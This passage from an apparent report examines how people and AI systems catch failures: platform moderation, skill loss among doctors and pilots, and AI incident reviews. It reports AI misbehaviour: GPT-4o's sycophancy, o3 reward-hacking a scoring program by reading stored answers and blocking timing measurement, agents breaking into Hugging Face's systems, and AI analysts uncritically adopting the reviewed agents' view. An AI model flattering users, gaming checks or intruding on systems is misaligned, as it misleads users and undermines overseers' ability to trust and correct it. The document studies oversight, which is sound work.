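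Written definitions do not guarantee consistent judgments, however. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news articles into incidents, hazards and background information. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) collects dozens of articles about the same job cuts. The monitor labelled a BBC article as a hazard, a Yahoo article with the same headline as background information, and *Le Monde*'s report as an incident. The texts may have differed, and newer models may do better, but AI systems, like human inspectors, can judge the same case differently.

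### Meta's replacement of reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

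Meta's early tests were favourable. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which review teams had caught before. User reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities fell by more than 80%.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that language models had taken over half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

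A model can make fewer errors than human reviewers overall but more on unusual posts. Suppose reviewers make 60 errors on routine posts and 40 on unusual ones, while a model makes 40 and 47. Total errors fall by 13%, from 100 to 87, but errors on unusual posts rise by 17.5%. Meta could rule this out by publishing its results for each kind of post.

The definition of an error matters too. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. This test is sensible for known failures, but if those reviewers do not recognise a new code word for a drug, it will not count a model's failure to recognise the word as an error.

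Some Meta employees told the *Financial Times* that the change was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta disputes this. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the company also denies replacing people to save money, although the *Financial Times* reported that it expects to save billions of dollars a year. The employees gave no error counts, so their complaints are more a reason to check Meta's averages than evidence that the averages are wrong.

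Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body the company created to review its moderation decisions, was cautiously positive. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. They also asked for regular audits and urged Meta to publish its tests, including results from different cultures and conflict zones.

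In October 2026, the Oversight Board began studying language-model moderation, using confidential access to Meta's system. It asked the public how such models compare with classifiers and human reviewers (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). Meta had already handed over half of the work by then.

### TikTok's job cuts

TikTok had about 500 moderation and safety staff in Britain in October 2024, according to union figures (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). A year later it was planning to cut more than 400 jobs in London (TUC, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*). It also announced about 150 job cuts in Berlin in 2025 and about 300 in Dublin in 2026 (Daily Observer, *TikTok to axe most human moderators, AI takes larger role*, 2026).

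AI did not take over all of this work. TikTok told the BBC it was concentrating its operations in fewer places, according to Ammon News' *TikTok to lay off hundreds of UK content moderators*. Agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal. Those workers may be just as careful but know less British slang. If moderation in Britain got worse, it would be hard to tell whether the software or the move abroad caused it.

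The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, warned that TikTok's cuts put up to 30 million users at risk. Chi Onwurah, chair of a parliamentary committee, asked TikTok whether it had assessed the danger to users before planning the cuts (TUC). In Germany, the union Ver.di warned that less human oversight would make it harder for TikTok to follow local rules. None of them had evidence that moderation had already worsened. The unions also had an interest in saving their members' jobs, and TikTok had an interest in the savings.

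TikTok replies that AI removed 97% of the harmful content the company detected between January and April 2026, and that 99% of this came down before any user saw it. Both percentages leave out harmful content that TikTok failed to detect, so they don't show how much it missed.

### What the error rates leave out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown could show that a model works well in German and badly in Estonian, but it would not cover Burmese or other languages that are not official in the EU.

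Platforms already have the data to calculate the share of removals they later reverse, but the result depends heavily on which removals are counted. In YouTube's figures for spring 2020, reversals were 1.4% of all removals but 50% of the removals that users appealed. A platform could halve the 1.4% by making appeals harder to file. Neither percentage counts harmful videos that stayed up.

Meta divides its wrongful removals by an even larger number, the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced in a quarter, and estimates the result at less than 0.1%. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Most posts are harmless and no moderator, human or automated, would consider removing them, so counting them makes almost any moderator look accurate.

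Prevalence is a better measure of what a platform misses than figures based on removals, because it is estimated from a sample of what people see. But someone has to judge the sample, and changes in how they judge it can change the estimate. Meta's estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples.

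Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence also. AI could label much larger samples, which would make the estimates more precise. But if the model that labels the sample misses the same kinds of harmful posts as the model that moderates the site, those posts will stay up and measured prevalence will stay low. Meta could guard against this by having people who know the relevant language and community label a random part of each sample without seeing the model's labels.

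### Noticing that a rule is missing

A language model can apply a new rule within hours, but somebody has to notice the activity, decide that it is harmful and write the rule. Meta's tests offer some evidence that AI can help with noticing. One system detected that somebody had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each change alone would look harmless to a human reviewer, but together they suggested that the account had been stolen. Another system identified a fake sports shop from its combination of a real logo, very low prices and an odd web address.

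These systems found signs that people had missed, so human reviewers are not always better at noticing what is out of place. But Meta already prohibited account theft and fraudulent shops, so these cases do not show whether a model would notice a harm that its instructions do not mention.

People can also be slow to write the rules, as they were for deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI). In September 2026, the Oversight Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). In one case, Meta had left up a fake video of a British local politician, and the Board ordered Meta to remove it because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026)). Meta could have removed that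 video under a rule it already had, so a missing rule was not the only problem.

Once a company has identified a harm, it can act against it on a large scale. In the three months to January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That figure counts advertisements caught after Meta knew what to look for, so it doesn't measure how long the apps had been advertising before anyone at Meta realised they were a problem.

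Evidence on coded language is thin. Meta says its new systems understand slang, emoji and regional code words that change quickly, but Aswad and colleagues say AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language. Neither gives figures. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, also told the Board that interpreting posts in context remains a problem.

Meta could test its claim on its own archive. It could take code words that moderators discovered, give a model the posts and rules from the month before each discovery, and count how often the model flagged something suspicious. The words would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might already have learned their meaning. Meta would also need to count false alarms, because a model that flags every unfamiliar phrase would find every code word.

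The case for AI is stronger in languages that platforms have neglected. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Where a platform had nobody who could read a language, a model replaces no one's judgment, and even a mediocre model may be an improvement. The United Nations criticised Facebook in 2019 for responding slowly to accusations that it was complicit in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. But a model that covers a language may still judge posts in it inaccurately, and a company without speakers of that language will have trouble noticing.

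Replacing reviewers also reduces the supply of training labels. Meta trained its models partly on decisions human reviewers made on appeal, and YouTube wrote in 2020 that human review was necessary to train and check its systems. If reviewers mostly handle cases that users have disputed, they will produce almost no labels for harmful posts that nobody reported.

User complaints can fill part of this gap when victims have a reason to report the harm, as with a new scam, but not when both parties are willing, as in a drug sale. Random checks would cover both kinds of harm but would be slow to find rare ones. Software that groups similar unexplained posts could speed up the search, leaving people to decide whether a pattern is harmful.

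### Product reviews by questionnaire

Meta has made a similar change at an earlier stage, when it decides whether a new feature is safe to release. People used to do nearly all of its privacy and social risk reviews. In 2025, NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them (Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*).

Meta's AI bases its risk assessment on a questionnaire that the product team fills in, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Suppose a team builds a feature that shows people which of their friends are nearby. The team truthfully answers that the feature uses location data and that users must switch it on. If nobody on the team has thought about a user whose violent former partner is still on their friends list, the danger may not appear in the answers.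 A human reviewer might ask about it, and so might a good language model if Meta let it question the team, but a model that only scores the form has only the team's answers to go on.

Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for "novel or complex issues". But the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods. Someone must also recognise an issue as novel before it reaches the experts. If the questionnaire sorts the issues, a new danger that looks like an ordinary feature will go to the AI.

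Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some automation could help but that the quality of reviews would suffer if the company pushed it too far. No published figures show how much automation is too much. Meta could investigate this because it said that products in the EU would keep a separate review process. When the same feature goes through both processes, the company could compare the risks identified in each and later check which of them caused harm.

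## Studies of skill loss in people who work with automation

Meta says that human experts will still handle its novel and complex product reviews, and American railroads still send someone to measure the track when a scanner reports a defect. Both arrangements assume that people stay good at work they now do less often. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that they would not, but she had few measurements to support this.

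An organisation can lose a skill in several ways. Experienced people may get out of practice. Newcomers who have a machine's help from the first day may never learn to work without it. The organisation may also stop hiring and training people for the skill, until nobody there can practise or teach it. Most measurements of skill loss concern experienced people, and many come from medicine, where clinics record what doctors find.

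### Pulp mills in the 1980s

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed workers at American pulp mills that were moving operators from the shop floor to computer screens in control rooms. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) records operators' accounts of what they could no longer sense. One had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy controlling it from numbers. Another missed seeing the pulp run over the side of a vat. An operator also said that you could feel in your feet that something was wrong with a fan, even if you didn't know what. The track inspectors' union makes a similar claim about its members.

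The operators also gained what Zuboff called intellective skill, the ability to work out from figures on a screen what was happening in the plant and why. An operator on the floor mainly knew his own equipment, but at a screen he could follow how a change at one stage affected the next. At one mill, operators who received up-to-date cost figures used them to make paper more cheaply.

Zuboff's interviews record what operators felt they had lost, but not how many faults they missed before and after the move. The operator who talked about the fan could not see how new people would learn to run a pulp mill. New people did learn, since pulp mills still run, and a vibration sensor can now detect a failing fan. But the interviews cannot show whether the new operators notice less than the old ones did.

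### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Like a gas surveyor, the doctor has to point the camera at the right places and recognise faint signs on a screen. AI systems mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience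 on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly 0.06 per colonoscopy. The missing growths therefore seem to have been mostly less dangerous ones, although advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

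No group of doctors worked without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could explain the drop in the detection rate. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths even without the AI. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it.

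With the AI switched on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, which is also puzzling. Earlier trials had found that AI raised the rate by about 8 points, which would have brought these doctors to 36%. Their rate was lower even than when they had worked alone a few months before, though that difference could be chance. The later patients may have had fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the unaided doctors in earlier trials had already come to rely on AI, which made its benefit look larger than it was.

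The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall in the detection rate. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The difference matters for anyone who keeps inspectors in reserve, because a person who has stopped searching carefully can start again sooner than one who has forgotten how. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, three of the study's authors called their work hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,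 found no direct evidence beyond this study that doctors who are used to AI perform worse without it.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

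| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the group's apparent gain almost disappeared.

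Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. He and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline might disappear once they stop using it. This would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits. But the Norwegian trial left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because the experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

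*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

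*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, a large cancer is hard to overlook, with or without AI, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed in ways the researchers' matching did not remove.

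### Missing what the machine misses

People can also do worse alongside a machine without losing any skill. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can appear the first time someone uses a system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a University of Nottingham team's experiment on 10 people who read mammograms (breast-screening X-rays). The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, judged the same 60 with a commercial AI system marking suspicious areas.

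The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. Working alone, the typical reader found 71% of those cancers, but only 39% with the AI's marks on the screen. The earlier break-even example assumed that inspectors and sensors miss known failures independently, but the mammogram readers' misses were not independent of the AI's once they could see its marks. A clinic could ask readers to record a judgment before the marks appear, though this would take some of the time the AI is supposed to save.

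The AI's false alarms did less harm. When it marked something on a healthy mammogram, readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they worked alone.

The test differed from ordinary work in ways that could have made the bias look larger or smaller. The researchers chose many mammograms that the AI got wrong, so it was wrong about 28 of the 60. Readers might trust a system more in a clinic, where it makes fewer mistakes. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the readers were experienced with mammograms but had seldom worked with AI, and might have learned its weaknesses over time.

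Experience gave more protection in a small test with brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes how nine readers reacted when AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. A false alarm gives an expert a spot to examine and reject, but when the AI misses something, nothing draws her attention to it. The same is true when a monitoring system raises no alert for a novel failure.

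People who read mammograms don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than from a human colleague. Pairs that included the AI were still less accurate overall because the AI raised more false alarms.

A system can perform very well even when the person in it contributes nothing of their own. In capsule endoscopy, patients swallow a tiny camera and a doctor reviews the video. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that doctors with AI missed 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 without it. But the AI had flagged every lesion they recorded, so if they could see the rest of the video, their own searching added nothing to what the software found.

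AI can also steer experts towards minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert programmers checked code with the help of AI-written reviews. The reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

### People who never learn the skill

Newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers compare them with other newcomers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did an unfamiliar coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

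The trial covered one short task, so it does not show what people would learn over a year. How participants used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin, who ran the trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) that some participants, such as those who asked the assistant conceptual questions, still learned well. However, those participants chose to work that way and may already have been keener to learn.

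The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the trial gives little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from their first patient.

Evidence about organisations that stop hiring for a skill is mostly anecdotal, like Ford's attempt to rehire its engineers. In a related case that Lenharo also describes, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. These were experienced people out of practice, but if a whole department forgets a task at the same time, no colleague is left to teach it.

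Some lost skills stop being necessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. His example is less reassuring about failures nobody has seen before, because surgeons already knew about these complications and had years to find other ways to treat them.

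### Whether practice prevents the decline

The best evidence on practice comes from airline pilots. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This suggests that practice preserves the skill, although the researchers did not assign pilots to routes at random.

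Practice at the controls may not preserve the ability to notice a fault. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues found that 16 airline pilots could still fly a simulated plane fairly well by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. An inspector might similarly remember how to use a gas camera but become slower to notice that something is wrong.

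Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The records would at least reveal a decline. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so if their decline was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Neither study compared doctors who alternated with doctors who always used AI. Mori told Lenharo that there was no established solution to deskilling.

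Unaided work may not be enough because it gives little feedback. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually does not find out that day. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. METEC's course for gas surveyors does much the same with planted leaks, and a railroad could use altered photographs of track. But such exercises would mostly give people practice at spotting known failures.

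## Incident reports on how AI failures were noticed

The main evidence on how people notice unplanned AI failures comes from the reports that AI developers and outside investigators publish afterwards, because exercises with planted defects cannot show this. The reports often show who or what detected the failure first: an automated test, an AI reviewer, a person reading transcripts, a user or an outsider.

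Incident reports are a biased sample because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. Developers also have little reason to publish a report when a test catches a problem before release. Suppose a company's updates contain 100 problems in a year. Tests catch 90 before release, users notice six, and nobody notices the other four. The public record might then contain only the six that users found, which would make the tests look useless. Counting reports therefore cannot show which kind of check works best, although a single report can explain how one failure got past particular checks.

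### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed four kinds of check:

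1. Offline evaluations. Staff ran the model on existing sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
2. Spot checks by experts, which staff called "vibe checks". Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model to get a feel for how it behaved. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but they also relied on judgment and taste. The purpose was to catch problems that the other checks might miss.
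3. Safety evaluations. These mostly concerned harm that a malicious user could do with the model, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and had people try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. A trial with a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the model.

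Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signs from users. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

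The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training on ratings also made the user trial a weaker test, because a model that has learned to win users' approval will probably win it in a trial too, whether or not its answers are good for them.

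OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

### What the testers had noticed

The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI still concluded that their impressions "were hinting at something important". The incident therefore only partly supports the reading that experts sensed a new kind of failure and managers trusted the numbers instead.

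The testers may have noticed the sycophancy but described it as a change in tone, since flattery does change a model's tone. Similarly, Polanyi's subjects anticipated the electric shock but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Or the testers may have disliked something harmless, such as a chattier style, which OpenAI connected with sycophancy only after it knew how the release had turned out.

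OpenAI did not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell how reliable a warning their unease was. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 good ones. A company that blocked every update they felt uneasy about would then block 19 good updates to stop 4 bad ones.

OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, the Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company can fail to test for a danger it knows about, but weaker evidence that experts can detect a danger nobody has imagined.

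Still, the experts warned OpenAI when the other checks did not, and the company could have acted on the warning without cancelling the update. According to Roy Morrison of the track inspectors' union, an inspector who senses a defect gets out of the truck and takes measurements. Similarly, OpenAI's testers could have collected the conversations that bothered them, and staff could have compared the old and new versions on a few hundred similar conversations. This might have delayed the release by a few days. If the company also recorded each tester's impressions and compared them with what happened after release, it would learn whose unease to take seriously, and the testers would find out when they had been right.

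### Scores that were too good

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found a different failure partly because it was suspicious of good results. It gives models programming and research tasks, which software scores. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that got high scores by cheating. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. Instead, its program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. It also kept the software from measuring the true running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

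METR looked for cheating in two sets of tasks, using a different method for each. On RE-Bench, staff read the runs with abnormally high scores. They found cheating in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups. This uncovered far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so no score can look suspiciously high. METR therefore had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the HCAST runs and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff used them only to choose which runs to read.

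METR also tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model. The AI reviewer found four cases of cheating and checking high scores found three, with two cases found by both methods. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five found. This is only a rough guess because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low. METR warned that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

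METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST but in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, so anyone who had checked only HCAST would have thought the problem rare. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see exactly how the software calculated its score.

METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating, so it already knew about this type of failure, although the particular tricks were new. It instructed the AI reviewer to look for cheating and for "hacky" ways to get a high score. The reviewer therefore showed that it could recognise new examples of a failure METR had described to it, but not that it could notice a failure nobody had described. Someone who knows what a normal score looks like can become suspicious of an impossibly high one without any such description.

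People still had to decide what counted as cheating. In one programming task, the models often tried to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as cheating because the models might have learned the behaviour by cheating in training. Staff found cheating easy to recognise when a model wrote out its plan openly. Otherwise, they sometimes had to know the task well and read the code carefully, and METR feared that it might later lose confidence in this manual review.

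o3 could often recognise its own cheating when somebody asked. METR showed it one of its plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. A developer who relied on the model's own answers would therefore miss some cases.

In a pilot with OpenAI, METR also tested an AI reviewer on o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran the reviewer on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious cases, plus ten chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating. Random cases can reveal what a reviewer misses, but ten are too few. If the reviewer had overlooked cheating in 5% of the remaining cases, a random sample of ten would still have a 60% chance of containing none of it.

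If developers use an AI reviewer to catch cheating and then penalise the model for it in training, the model may learn to cheat in ways the reviewer does not detect. METR preferred to fix the loophole in the scoring software. It also warned that if blatant cheating disappeared, developers should look more carefully before concluding that they had solved the problem.

### Complaints from Claude's users

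Users were the first to notice when Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for unusually long inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

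Anthropic ran benchmarks, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks did not show a decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it investigated only when the complaints kept increasing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

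The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers, it affected 16% of them in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Users were right that there was a problem, but only someone who knew what had changed inside the company could explain it. Diagnosis was harder because three faults with different symptoms overlapped. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, so it now checks for at least one of these failures.

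| Failure | What first drew attention to it | Checks that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Expert testers, vaguely, then users and staff after release | Offline evaluations, safety evaluations, user trial |
| Cheating on RE-Bench | People reading runs with abnormally high scores | Scoring software |
| Cheating on HCAST | An AI reviewer, then people reading what it flagged | Scoring software |
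| Worse answers from Claude | Users | Benchmarks, spot checks, release to small groups |

Users are useful as inspectors mainly because thousands of complaints form a pattern, whereas one person can hardly tell a faulty server from an unlucky answer. They are less useful when they enjoy the failure, as users in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic model seemed to. They can't help with AI agents that work only inside a developer's own systems, because no customer sees what those agents do.

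### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their work shows how hard it is for people to review what so many agents have done, but it does not show how people detect such a failure, because the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong.

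*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that the researchers spent at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words and would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, three people reading full time would need more than 20 years to read them all.

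The selection of transcripts mattered too. The researchers started with about 285, which OpenAI said it had chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Such a search mostly finds what the searchers already suspect. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main communication channel. The researchers say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. To check what was still missing, they tried to trace 100 random messages to transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

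The researchers relied on AI analysts for most of the reading. These were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they often directed other copies. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked as much as they could, but short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they often had to accept what the analysts reported.

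Wijk and colleagues found that an analyst would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worried that the summaries were too generous about the agents' reasoning and deception, and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

One possible reason is that a transcript usually contains only the agent's own justification for what it did. An inspector who hears only the factory manager's account faces a similar problem, but she can check the equipment herself. The analysts also ran on the same model as about 5% of the agents under review. The researchers did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

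The researchers could recognise this bias because they had read some of the material themselves and could compare the summaries with it. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, although better instructions reduced the errors somewhat. These are the impressions of three people who did not measure an error rate, and controlled tests are a better source for one. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not have done the investigation in the available time without AI.

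### Evaluators at Anthropic

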